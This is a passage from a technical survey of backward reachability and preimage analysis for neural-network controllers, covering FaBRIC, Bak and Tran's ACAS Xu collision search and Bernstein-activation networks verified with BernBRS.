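| Unicycle | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
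| Attitude control | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

DRiPy's sets were over 40 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's for the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller for attitude control. The operating domain for attitude control has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's set fills 63% of that domain and would rule out only the remaining 37%, while DRiPy's set fills 0.02%.

Part of the difference comes from the 15-minute limit on each solver call, which HyBReach-MILP often reached. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound on each variable, but a looser one. HyBReach-MILP also needed a coarser enclosure for attitude control to avoid timing out. On TORA, where time was not a problem, its set was slightly tighter than DRiPy's without refinement.

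The paper does not estimate the volumes of the true may sets, so it gives no approximation ratios. DRiPy's set for attitude control has about 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe set it starts from, or about eight times the width in an average dimension. Some of that growth may be over-approximation error, but the paper does not show how much.

### Finding states that must reach the goal

An inner set needs a different approach, because minimizing and maximizing each variable gives a box that is too large. FaBRIC looks for a box inside the outer set and uses forward analysis to compute an outer approximation of all the states that can follow from that box. If this approximation lies inside the goal, every state in the box must reach the goal, whatever the disturbance. This guarantee holds even when the forward bounds are loose, though FaBRIC may then reject a box whose states all reach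 the goal.

FaBRIC has three ways to propose a box. One of them, SHARP, shrinks the outer box toward its center, by a separate factor in each dimension, and searches for the largest factors that pass the check. In the example with the interval [1, 2], it would shrink [1.8, 4.2] by a third and find the exact must set, [2.2, 3.8], because both intervals have the same center. If the must set lies off to one side, SHARP can return only a small box. It also needs a forward analysis for every size it tries.

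CRISP reduces the number of forward analyses by sampling. It draws points evenly from the outer set, keeps those that always land in the goal and fits a large box inside their convex hull. If the must set has a hole, as a ring does, the box may cover the hole and fail the check. CLEAN handles such shapes by looking for a large box that contains none of the sampled points that can miss the goal. Its optimization problem uses 0-or-1 variables for each of these points to choose a dimension in which the box excludes the point, so the problem grows with the number of points. When a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the check, the algorithm samples again inside that box, up to ten times.

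In practice, CRISP and CLEAN maximize the sum of the box's half-widths instead of its volume, which keeps the programs simpler. This can favor long, thin boxes. A box measuring 10 by 0.1 has a larger sum than one measuring 3 by 3, but only a ninth of the area.

The team compared these methods with *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025), which builds an inner set from many small pieces. BURNS picks a state that reaches the goal and uses a mixed-integer program to find the nearest state that can miss it. The distance between them is the radius of a ball in which every state reaches the goal. The program encloses the dynamics in the same way as the outer-set methods. The resulting error is again safe, because a looser enclosure can only bring the nearest apparent miss closer and make the ball smaller. The proof assumes that the solver finds the true minimum, since a more distant miss would give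 a ball that is too large.

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot moving in two dimensions, going back seven steps. With 15 balls per step, the inner sets covered 64% to 89% of the true sets and took 8.5 minutes in total to compute. With 25 balls, they covered 80% to 96% and took 13.2 minutes. The seventh step alone took more than half the time, because the program contains a copy of the network and dynamics for every step.

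FaBRIC uses its own version of BURNS for the comparison. The table shows the volumes of the inner sets after five steps, again for the medium networks.

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.00064 (33 s) | 0.000019 (7 s) | 0.00038 (9 s) | 0.0000024 (7 s) |
| Unicycle | none (1,524 s) | 0.0059 (126 s) | 0.034 (117 s) | 0.015 (36 s) |
| Attitude control | failed | 0.00013 (18,528 s) | 0.00067 (5,724 s) | 0.00045 (14,280 s) |

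BURNS found the largest inner sets for TORA, since a union of balls can follow a shape that a single box can't. For attitude control it found almost no starting states, because it samples them from the whole domain, and CRISP's inner set fills only about one part in 900 million of that. Even BURNS's 50 million samples would be unlikely to hit a region that small. CRISP and CLEAN avoid the problem by sampling from the outer set.

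All the inner sets are small. The goals for the unicycle and attitude control each have a volume of 1, so CRISP's sets have 3.4% and 0.07% of the goal's volume. To be useful, an inner set has to be large enough to contain every state the system could be in at that point. The comparison also omits an earlier method for nonlinear systems, although *The FABRIC Strategy* describes BURNS as the only one. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) computed inner sets with constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes restricted by linear equations.

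### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides a period of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. OvertPoly computes the states the system can reach after each of the first F steps, and the backward algorithms cover the remaining B.

FaBRIC proves that the system reaches its goal by checking that the forward set at step F lies inside the inner must set for B steps. In the one-dimensional example, if the system starts in [6, 7], one forward step gives [2.9, 3.6]. This lies inside the must set, [2.2, 3.8], so the system is certain to be in the goal after two steps.

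To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, FaBRIC checks that no forward set up to step F intersects it. It also checks that the forward set at step F is disjoint from the outer may sets for every number of steps from 0 to B, because the system could enter the unsafe set at any remaining step.

The outer sets contain only states in the operating domain, so the second test also requires the system to stay in that domain during the last B steps. In the paper's appendix, the unicycle's domain covers speeds from −1 to 1, but its starting speed is about 1.5. At least one of these figures may be a misprint.

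The table compares FaBRIC with OvertPoly alone, using the medium networks. FaBRIC used DRiPy for avoidance and CRISP for goals.

| System | Steps forward + back | OvertPoly alone | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

With the large unicycle network, FaBRIC was 7.6 times faster for the goal and 7.2 times faster for avoidance. It ran only three of the 50 steps backward, which suggests that the last forward steps had taken most of the time. For attitude control, FaBRIC was about 1.7 times faster for avoidance but slower for the goal, and on TORA it was slower for both.

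These ratios favor FaBRIC, because one forward analysis settles both questions while FaBRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. When its two times are added, FaBRIC was still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, but it took about twice as long as OvertPoly for attitude control. An implementation that reused forward steps for both questions would take less time than this sum.

The team expected backward steps to take more computation than forward ones, and always ran at least three-quarters of the steps forward. A backward step encodes the same network and dynamics as a forward one, but over a domain that is initially much larger. DRiPy then repeats the calculation as it shrinks the domain, and computing an inner set also requires forward analyses.

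The measured times only partly follow this pattern. On TORA, DRiPy averaged about 1 second per step, compared with 0.1 seconds for OvertPoly. On attitude control, DRiPy was faster, averaging about 210 seconds per step to OvertPoly's 580. The slowest part there was computing the inner sets with CRISP, which took 95 minutes to go back five steps, almost as long as OvertPoly took for all ten steps forward. The best division between forward and backward steps therefore depends on the system and the question, and the team chose it by hand.

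According to *The FABRIC Strategy*, a 2025 method by Wang and others combines forward and backward analysis for a simpler case, refining the domain of loops with linear dynamics.

### Faster forward analysis

FaBRIC's speed advantage is measured against OvertPoly, and forward analysis has since become much faster. In September 2026, three members of the FaBRIC team, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, published *Closing the Loop*, which replaces OvertPoly's mixed-integer programs with bound propagation on a graphics processor. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, treats the whole sequence of time steps as one large network. It encloses each nonlinear part of the dynamics between two linear functions, so CROWN-family methods can handle it like an activation function. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by either fixing a neuron's state or dividing the range of a state variable at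 any time step.

On the 2025 ARCH problems, CLIPPER verified TORA in 0.7 seconds, compared with 562 for OvertPoly, and the unicycle in 79 seconds, compared with 3,941. The unicycle speedup was about 50 times, while FaBRIC's best there was 7.6 times. CORA took only 13 seconds on the unicycle. In 3.5 seconds, CLIPPER also verified an attitude controller whose sigmoid activations OvertPoly could not handle.

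We can't compare FaBRIC and CLIPPER directly from these figures because the two papers used different controllers, goals and time steps. OvertPoly took 562 seconds on one version of TORA and about 2 seconds on the other. Still, a 50-fold speedup leaves little reason to add backward steps purely for speed on problems like the unicycle.

CLIPPER's results also show that the controller can add little error in the forward direction. In the first pass over the unicycle problem, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable, and across all the ARCH problems CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split. Almost all the error came from the dynamics. Cutting the set of states at intermediate steps reduced this error, giving final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set into the same number of pieces. CLIPPER and the other tools all failed to solve two of the 12 problems,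 a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking with another.

The case for backward sets is stronger where forward analysis has problems other than speed. If a forward method encloses both groups of the ground robot's paths in one convex set, the proof fails however fast the method runs. CLIPPER's intermediate cuts might separate the two groups, but *Closing the Loop* doesn't test this case separately. A backward set also doesn't depend on where the system starts. Once BURNS had computed its inner sets, it could check a new starting area in less than 0.1 seconds, whereas a forward method has to start over. The backward sets also revealed the fault in the robot's headings because they covered an area far from the starting point.

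Faster forward analysis could also make inner sets more practical, since every candidate box must pass a forward check. CLIPPER could replace OvertPoly in that check, but *Closing the Loop* includes no backward steps, so it doesn't show how much time this would save.

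## Searching backwards from a collision: the ACAS Xu networks

DRiPy has to enclose nonlinear dynamics and encode the whole controller in every program it solves. A simpler method is possible if the controller can give only a few commands. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied such a method to neural networks that imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns to the left or right. They tried to prove that an aircraft following these networks never collides with another, but their program found collisions, usually in less than a minute.

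### Forty-five networks in a loop

The prototype was a lookup table, like the one behind VerticalCAS. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the first tables needed hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the values barely changed reduced this to about 2 gigabytes, and the networks that then replaced the table needed only 5 megabytes of weights.

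The system runs once a second and has seven inputs. Five go into a network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship), and the speeds of both. The system uses the other two to select the network. These are the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (rounded to one of nine values). This makes 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons.

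Every network scores the same five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to either side at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft follows the best-scoring advisory for one second, and that advisory helps select the next network. If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the time input stays at zero and the system uses only five networks.

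Most verification of these networks has looked at one decision at a time. One standard property, for example, requires a network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Satisfying this property doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because an encounter can involve 60 or more decisions by several networks. A later network might reverse the turn, or the aircraft might be too slow to get out of the way. Failing such a property doesn't prove that the aircraft will collide either. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked ten standard properties on the lookup tables themselves, and four failed for at least one table.

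Checking single decisions can prove safety if someone has already proved that the permitted decisions always keep the aircraft apart. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this approach for networks that give vertical advisories. It found unsafe advisories, including one to descend that came immediately after one to climb.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analyzed the whole loop, working forward from ten small starting areas with both aircraft at the same altitude. They proved all ten safe, but these proofs don't cover encounters that start elsewhere.

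### Making a turn linear

Bak and Tran considered the system's full range of speeds and angles, under ideal conditions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed constant, follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". There is no sensor error. A real system would face much worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

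An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the networks' range. It counts as a collision (in aviation terms, a near mid-air collision) if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they have lost vertical separation. The analysis checks for collisions only at the end of each one-second step.

The motion of a turning aircraft is nonlinear if its state consists of speed and heading. Bak and Tran use the two components of its velocity, v₁ and v₂, instead. If the aircraft turns at a constant rate c, then

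rate of change of v₁ = −c·v₂,
rate of change of v₂ = c·v₁.

These equations are linear, and each of the five advisories fixes c, so one of five known matrices describes each second of flight. Multiplying a state by the inverse of one of these matrices gives the exact state one second earlier under the corresponding advisory.

### The search

The network still has to be related to the motion. Bak and Tran quantize the state, which means that they divide the possible states into cells and round each state to a representative point of its cell before running the network. Every state in a cell then gets the same advisory, and running the network once is enough to find it. The cells divide the relative position of the two aircraft, the ownship's heading and both speeds. The search works as follows:

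1. Divide the collision states into small pieces. By symmetry, the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east. Pair each piece with every advisory that could have been in force during the last second, and consider both constant and changing vertical separation.
2. Apply the inverse matrix for that advisory to find the states one second earlier.
3. List the cells that overlap these states. For each of the five possible advisories before that, run the network it selects once on each cell.
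4. Keep a cell only if the network's output is the advisory from step 2. From any other cell, the system would not have made that turn.
5. If a remaining cell lies wholly beyond 60,760 feet, report an unsafe path.
6. Otherwise, go back another second from the remaining states, using the earlier advisory from step 3. If every branch runs out of states, the piece is safe.

If every cell matches the advisory, the search traces the whole set backwards. If only eight of nine match, it splits the set along the cell boundaries and traces the eight matching parts backwards separately.

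This search can't miss a path that leads to a collision, because the path's state one second before the collision must be among those found in step 2, in a cell whose advisory matches, so step 4 keeps it. The same is true at every earlier second. In theory, a path could go back forever without leaving the networks' range, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

The algorithm never inverts the network. Like BReach-LP, it starts from the states that the dynamics allow, but it finds the advisory by running the network forward instead of bounding its output. It therefore works with any architecture, and a larger network only makes each run slower. The main limit is the number of cells, and Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, caution that quantization may not suit controllers with more inputs.

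The program still approximates each cell of speeds and headings by enclosing it in a five-sided polygon, because the cell has curved edges when expressed in velocity components. With headings in steps of 1.5 degrees, the polygon includes speeds outside the cell's range by less than 0.01%.

### What quantization changes

Quantizing the controller changes some of its advisories. If a cell straddles the border between "turn left" and "turn right", the original network gives each advisory in part of the cell, while the quantized one gives the same advisory throughout. Proving the quantized system safe therefore doesn't prove the original safe, and a collision in the quantized system might not happen in the original.

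Bak and Tran test each collision by simulating the encounter with the original networks, starting from a point well inside the set of unsafe starting states. If the aircraft still collide, the original system is unsafe, regardless of the cells used. If they don't, Bak and Tran halve the cell size for position, speed or heading, taking each in turn, and search again.

The completeness theorem states that this refinement eventually either proves the quantized system safe or finds a collision in the original one. The quantized system can be safe while the original still has rare collisions, so an operator would have to fly the quantized controller to benefit from the proof. That controller usually performs slightly worse than the original.

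### Four collisions

The first search covered ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The cells were 500 feet wide, with steps of 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This divided the collision set into 1,267,200 pieces, which a server with 128 virtual processors could check in parallel. The collisions the search found also occurred without quantization. The table shows the four encounters that Bak and Tran report in detail, all of which use the original networks. Two come from this search and two from narrower ones.

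| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final separation (ft) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | Turned as soon as the intruder was in range |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | Turned back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | Kept turning right until the end |
| 111 | 390 | 471 | Switched from a left turn to a right turn |

The starting positions and speeds show how close the aircraft would have come if the ownship had flown straight, without the system. In the first encounter, they would still have come within about 490 feet of each other, and Bak and Tran suggest giving the networks a longer range so that the turn can start earlier. In the second, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, so the system caused the collision.

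The usual safety statistics can hide such cases. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes the internationally accepted measure, the risk ratio, which compares the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions but causes a few can still have a good ratio.

The fourth encounter lasted more than two and a half minutes. Sixteen seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction passed from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. These directions are almost the same, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the angle a strong candidate for the cause. The jump resembles the fault in the robot whose headings ran from 0 to 2π. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety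 Nets*, also suspect that it causes errors in collision-avoidance networks. They propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which have no jump, but have not yet tested this.

### Where the search proved safety

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The search proved the quantized system safe for every intruder speed, checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. The slowest piece took 63 seconds.

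This result is narrow, because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners usually cruise. The quantized system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. Refining the cells then led to the third encounter in the table, which shows that the original networks are also unsafe in this range. The separation in that collision was 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit. The fourth encounter shows that restricting the intruder to low speeds didn't make the system safe either.

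Random testing can also find collisions, but it rarely finds those at unusual speeds. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. The slowest intruder in these collisions flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the fourth encounter above. When the vertical separation was changing, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision.

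These rates depend heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random encounters with an intruder flying straight and found a collision rate of 0.0008%. When the intruder made a constant turn, the rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%, depending on the turn.

### The forward proof from 2019

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved a similar system, HorizontalCAS, safe by working forward. Their analysis starts 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, with every cell of the state space marked as reachable. For each cell, a verifier lists all the advisories the network could give there. The analysis then marks every cell the aircraft could enter during the next second, adds the cells at the edge of the sensor's range in case a new intruder appears, and repeats. The set of reachable cells always left a gap of at least 1,046 feet around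 the ownship, and it stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, so the proof holds for all later times.

This proof covers only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The networks were also smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, and they used Cartesian coordinates because polar coordinates made the bounds on the motion too loose. Even so, the analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries to the verifier and 227 hours of processor time.

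Bak and Tran ran their search on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the quantized system safe in 60.6 seconds. Their 128 virtual processors can do about 2.2 hours of work in that time, so the saving over 227 hours is about a hundredfold in processor time, less than the elapsed time alone would suggest.

Both studies found safety at these speeds, so their results are consistent. The four collisions occurred at other speeds, all with the intruder faster than the ownship. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety even when the speeds were equal, but that failure did not show that a collision was possible, because their method over-approximates the reachable states. The backward search gives a specific starting state, so a simulation can check whether the collision is real.

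The forward proof is stronger in other respects, because it covers the networks themselves, without quantization, and can allow for imperfect flying. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to give advisories more readily, then proved safety with both aircraft's turn rates varying by up to 0.2 degrees per second. Bak and Tran's proofs allow no variation in turn rate.

### The prototype and the system in use

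Bak and Tran's result applies to networks that imitate an early prototype, not to ACAS Xu as it operates today. Katz and colleagues explain that the logic accepted by regulators uses a numeric table, and that compressing that table with neural networks is still being researched. The accepted logic also allows for uncertainty about the intruder's position by averaging the table's scores over the possible states, and it adds further penalties during flight. ACAS Xu can advise climbing or descending as well as turning, which might avoid some of these collisions.

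Bak and Tran didn't replay the encounters with the original table, so we don't know which collisions the compression introduced. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu's tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the states that needed no maneuver, but on only 57% to 70% of those that did. Boniol and colleagues don't say whether the networks were trained on the same version of the tables, so later changes to the tables might explain part of the mismatch.

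Researchers have recently looked for ways to compress the tables without errors. Boniol and colleagues, who cite Bak and Tran's paper, use binary decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a table only once. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory, but it discarded the scores the system needs when there are several intruders. Christensen and colleagues keep the neural networks but add a list of every grid point where the networks differ from the table. For HorizontalCAS, the networks and the list together take less than 5 megabytes.

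Both methods round the aircraft's state to a grid point before choosing an advisory, so a search like Bak and Tran's could in principle check them for collisions. The search would have to be adapted somewhat, because the two methods' grids use distances and angles instead of Cartesian coordinates. Neither paper attempts this. A method that reproduces a table exactly also preserves any collisions the table allows.

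## Networks designed to be easier to invert: a running robot and a sentiment classifier

Engineers can make backward analysis easier before they train a network. Matoba and Fleuret, for example, chose a network small enough to invert exactly. Engineers can also replace the ReLU with an activation that is easy to bound tightly. Much of the difficulty comes from the ReLU's flat side, where it maps every negative input to zero.

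### Curves that their own coefficients bound

Khedr and Shoukry, in *DeepBern-Nets*, proposed using Bernstein polynomials as activations. A Bernstein activation of degree n on an interval [l, u] has the form

σ(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + cₙBₙ(z),
Bₖ(z) = C(n, k)(z − l)^k(u − z)^(n−k)/(u − l)^n.

The network learns the coefficients c₀ to cₙ along with its weights, so each neuron can have a differently shaped activation. The interval covers the neuron's possible inputs.

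On this interval, the functions Bₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so σ(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and largest of them. The first and last coefficients are σ(l) and σ(u).

If the neuron's input lies in a smaller interval, a verifier can find the coefficients for that interval by repeatedly averaging the old ones. The bounds can only get tighter. For example, z² on [−1, 1] has the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which give bounds of −1 and 1, although z² is never negative. To cut the interval at 0, we average neighboring coefficients to get 0 and 0, then average those to get 0. This gives the coefficients 1, 0, 0 on [−1, 0] and 0, 0, 1 on [0, 1], and both sets give the exact range, 0 to 1. The coefficients on [0, 1] never decrease, which proves that z² never decreases there.

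Khedr and Shoukry used these properties for forward verification. For a digit classifier with 190,426 parameters, they proved that 88.7% of test images were robust to pixel changes of up to 0.01. They could not prove this for any of the images using interval arithmetic that ignored the coefficients. But their classifiers for color photographs were only 47% to 55% accurate, and tracking the intervals added 0.2 to 5 times the normal training time.

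Bernstein networks may need fewer neurons than ReLU networks. Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues (2026) compared the two on particle-physics data in *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations*. A Bernstein network with 72,578 parameters scored higher than a ReLU network with 9.8 million. This exaggerates the advantage, because a ReLU network with 3.2 million parameters scored almost as well as the larger one. At the smallest size tested, the Bernstein network needed about 20% more parameters than the ReLU network to beat it.

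The flexibility of these activations can make them harder to invert. In another test by Albool and colleagues, a single Bernstein neuron learned a parabola and correctly classified four clusters arranged like a checkerboard, while a single ReLU neuron reached 76.5% accuracy. The parabola works because it gives the same output for two separate ranges of inputs, which also means its preimages can be disconnected.

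### Bounding forward and contracting backward

BernBRS, the method of Albool and Shoukry, divides the problem into patterns. A pattern consists of a box of inputs and an interval for each hidden neuron. The first pattern covers the whole domain, and the algorithm processes each pattern as follows:

1. Bound the network forward over the pattern, giving linear lower and upper bounds on each quantity that the target restricts.
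2. Discard the pattern if the bounds prove that no input in it reaches the target. Accept it into both the inner and the outer set if they prove that every input does.
3. Otherwise, work backward from the target to shrink the neurons' intervals and the input box. Then repeat the forward bounds over the smaller pattern, up to a set number of rounds.
4. If the pattern is still undecided, split it and return the parts to the queue. When the computing budget runs out, use the lower and upper bounds to extract an inner and an outer piece from each remaining pattern.

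The forward bounds enclose each activation between two parallel lines. Their slope s is that of the straight line joining the ends of the curve. If ξ₀ to ξₙ are evenly spaced points across the neuron's interval, the smallest and largest values of cᵢ − sξᵢ give the heights of the two lines. For z² on [0, 1], the slope is 1 and the three differences are 0, −0.5 and 0, so

z − 0.5 ≤ z² ≤ z.

BernBRS also computes the differences separately on each half of the interval, without changing the slope. In this example, this raises the lower line to z − 0.25, which touches the curve. Back-substitution then combines the lines of all the neurons, as in CROWN.

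The backward step isolates one neuron at a time. Suppose the target requires w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ ≤ t, where the a's are the last layer's activations. Then

wₖaₖ ≤ t − (the smallest possible sum of the other terms).

Dividing by wₖ gives a new limit on aₖ. Relaxed clipping uses the same rearrangement to shrink an input box, but BernBRS applies it to every layer.

BernBRS uses bisection to carry a limit on a neuron's output back to its input. If the activation is increasing and its output must be at least 0.25, the algorithm repeatedly halves an interval containing the input where the output equals 0.25. It stops after 60 halvings and keeps the outer end of the interval, so it never excludes a valid input. This works only if the coefficients prove that the activation never changes direction (is monotone). Other neurons keep their old intervals until a split makes them monotone.

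We can follow these steps for a network with one neuron, f(x) = x², with x between −1 and 1 and the target f(x) ≥ 0.25. The preimage consists of [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. The first forward bounds show only that f(x) is between 0 and 1, and the activation is not monotone, so BernBRS splits at 0. On the right half the activation is increasing, and bisection shrinks the interval to [0.5, 1], apart from a negligible rounding margin. The new forward bounds are

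1.5x − 0.5625 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.5x − 0.5.

The upper bound reaches 0.25 at x = 0.5, so the outer piece is [0.5, 1], which is exact. The lower bound reaches 0.25 at about x = 0.542, so the inner piece is [0.542, 1], which covers 92% of the right half of the preimage. The left half is a mirror image. One run gives both the outer and inner sets, whereas PREMAP needs a separate run for each.

### Choosing what to split

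Parallel lines make it easy to tell which neurons cause the looseness. The lower and upper bounds on an output have the same slope, so the gap between them is constant over the pattern. It equals

|λ₁|β₁ + |λ₂|β₂ + … ,

with one term per hidden neuron. β is the vertical distance between the neuron's two lines, and λ is the weight that back-substitution gives its activation. The terms account for the whole gap.

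BernBRS uses them to estimate how much each split would help. Halving a neuron's interval cuts the distance between its lines to about a quarter, so it should remove about three-quarters of that neuron's term. Halving an input's range narrows many neurons' intervals, but each only in proportion to the input's influence on that neuron. If 784 pixels influence a neuron equally, halving one pixel's range removes only about 0.13% of its term. With a single input, the two kinds of split remove the same amount. BernBRS therefore tends to split inputs when there are few of them and neurons when there are many, which is consistent with PREMAP's results. It does not need trial splits to make this choice.

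Halving a neuron's interval can still be wasteful when there are many inputs, because the interval covers the case where all the inputs take their most extreme values together, which almost never happens. For a typical first-layer neuron with 1,024 inputs, the central 9% or so of the interval contains all but 0.006% of the volume. BernBRS can restrict several neurons to such ranges together, creating one pattern in which they are all in their central ranges and separate patterns for the exceptions. For p neurons, this creates at most 2p + 1 patterns, instead of the 3^p needed to combine three ranges per neuron in every possible way. The algorithm uses samples to choose the central ranges, but the exceptions remain in the queue, so the result stays sound.

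### Image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters

Albool and Shoukry first checked BernBRS on random networks with two inputs, where a fine grid gives the true preimage. In 859 runs, they found no point that contradicted either set.

They then tested classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. The input region was a box around a test image, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.02 or 8/255 (about 0.031). For the target, they required the correct label's margin over the others to exceed its median in the box, so that about half the box belonged to the preimage.

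One kind of network was trained with bi-Lipschitz training, which requires every activation to be increasing and keeps the weights between hidden layers from stretching any direction more than four times as much as another. The other kind was trained with certified training, which penalizes a network for errors that its bounds can't rule out near each training image.

The inner ratio is the share of the preimage that the inner set covers. For outer sets, Albool and Shoukry report the true volume divided by the outer volume. This is the inverse of the approximation ratio used so far, so the table converts their averages to approximation ratios. All the networks have four hidden layers, and each pixel can change by up to 8/255. Using the whole box as the outer set would give an approximation ratio of about 2.

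| Images | Training | Inner ratio, 100 neurons per layer | Inner ratio, 500 per layer | Approximation ratio, 100 per layer | Approximation ratio, 500 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | bi-Lipschitz | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Digits | certified | 0.70 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 1.82 |
| Traffic signs | bi-Lipschitz | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Traffic signs | certified | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
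| Objects | bi-Lipschitz | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| Objects | certified | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.75 | 1.97 |

Across all the tests, including those with shallower networks and smaller boxes, the average inner ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.85. The largest network had 2.3 million parameters, and no run took longer than 176 seconds. In the worst case, BernBRS could process a large network but provided almost no information about its preimage.

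The bi-Lipschitz networks held up much better as they grew. Their activations are monotone from the start, so the backward step can invert all of them. This may explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because Albool and Shoukry also weakened the certified training for wider networks, reducing the pixel changes it guarded against from 0.01 to 0.001 for digits.

The comparison method was the CROWN-based backward method of Rober and colleagues, adapted to Bernstein networks and given similar computing time. Its inner ratio was 0 in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them. It made a median of 4,095 splits, about ten times as many as BernBRS. The adapted method is a weak competitor for images because it splits only on inputs. The comparison left out PREMAP and INVPROP because both are formulated for ReLU networks. We therefore don't know whether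 a Bernstein network with BernBRS gives tighter sets than an equally accurate ReLU network with PREMAP2.

### Tracing a running robot's falls

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. Its state has 17 variables, including height, pitch, speed and joint angles, and its controller sets six joint motors. Albool and Shoukry trained a controller with one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In 50 runs of 1,000 steps, the robot fell eight times by pitching more than 1 radian (57 degrees) without recovering. They analyzed five of these falls.

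For each fall, they traced the preimage of a pitch of at least 1 radian back by 1 to 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, so up to one second. BernBRS can't analyze the simulator itself, so they replaced its motion with a linear approximation around the path the robot took:

next state = Aₜx + Bₜu + cₜ,

with different matrices for each time step t. They combined the controller and this approximation into one network, much as Kotha and colleagues did for the double integrator. Twenty steps gave 40 layers and 3,360 neurons.

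The activations in this network must pass the state through unchanged. A Bernstein neuron can do this exactly if its coefficients are evenly spaced from l to u, which makes σ(z) equal to z. Its two bounding lines then coincide, so it adds nothing to the gap and BernBRS never splits it.

The starting boxes represented uncertainty about the robot's state. In the wider ones, the pitch could vary by 0.16 radians either way and the forward speed by 1.6 meters per second. In the linear model, every state in the inner set leads to a fall, and no state outside the outer set does. The network has only 17 inputs, and 99.6% of the splits were on inputs. The CROWN-based method proved less on average than BernBRS. It did not overtake BernBRS on any of the 185 boxes where Albool and Shoukry let it use more computing time than BernBRS.

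These certificates cover the actual controller, but only when combined with the linear approximation of the robot's motion. They don't prove that the simulated robot would fall or stay upright, and they prove even less about a physical robot. A foot that touches the ground slightly earlier changes the forces abruptly, which a linear approximation around one path can't represent. In one of the five falls, the path used for the approximation differed from the recorded one by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the narrower box. Some states in the linear model reached values around a million, far beyond what is physically possible.

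Albool and Shoukry replayed states from the inner sets in MuJoCo to see whether the robot fell, but they don't report how often it did. Such a test could reveal errors in the linear model, but it could not prove that the certificates hold in the simulator.

### Changing a word in a film review

The second application uses TinyBERT, a small language model with four processing blocks. Like most language models, it is a transformer. Albool and Shoukry trained it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They asked which words could replace one word of a sentence without changing its label.

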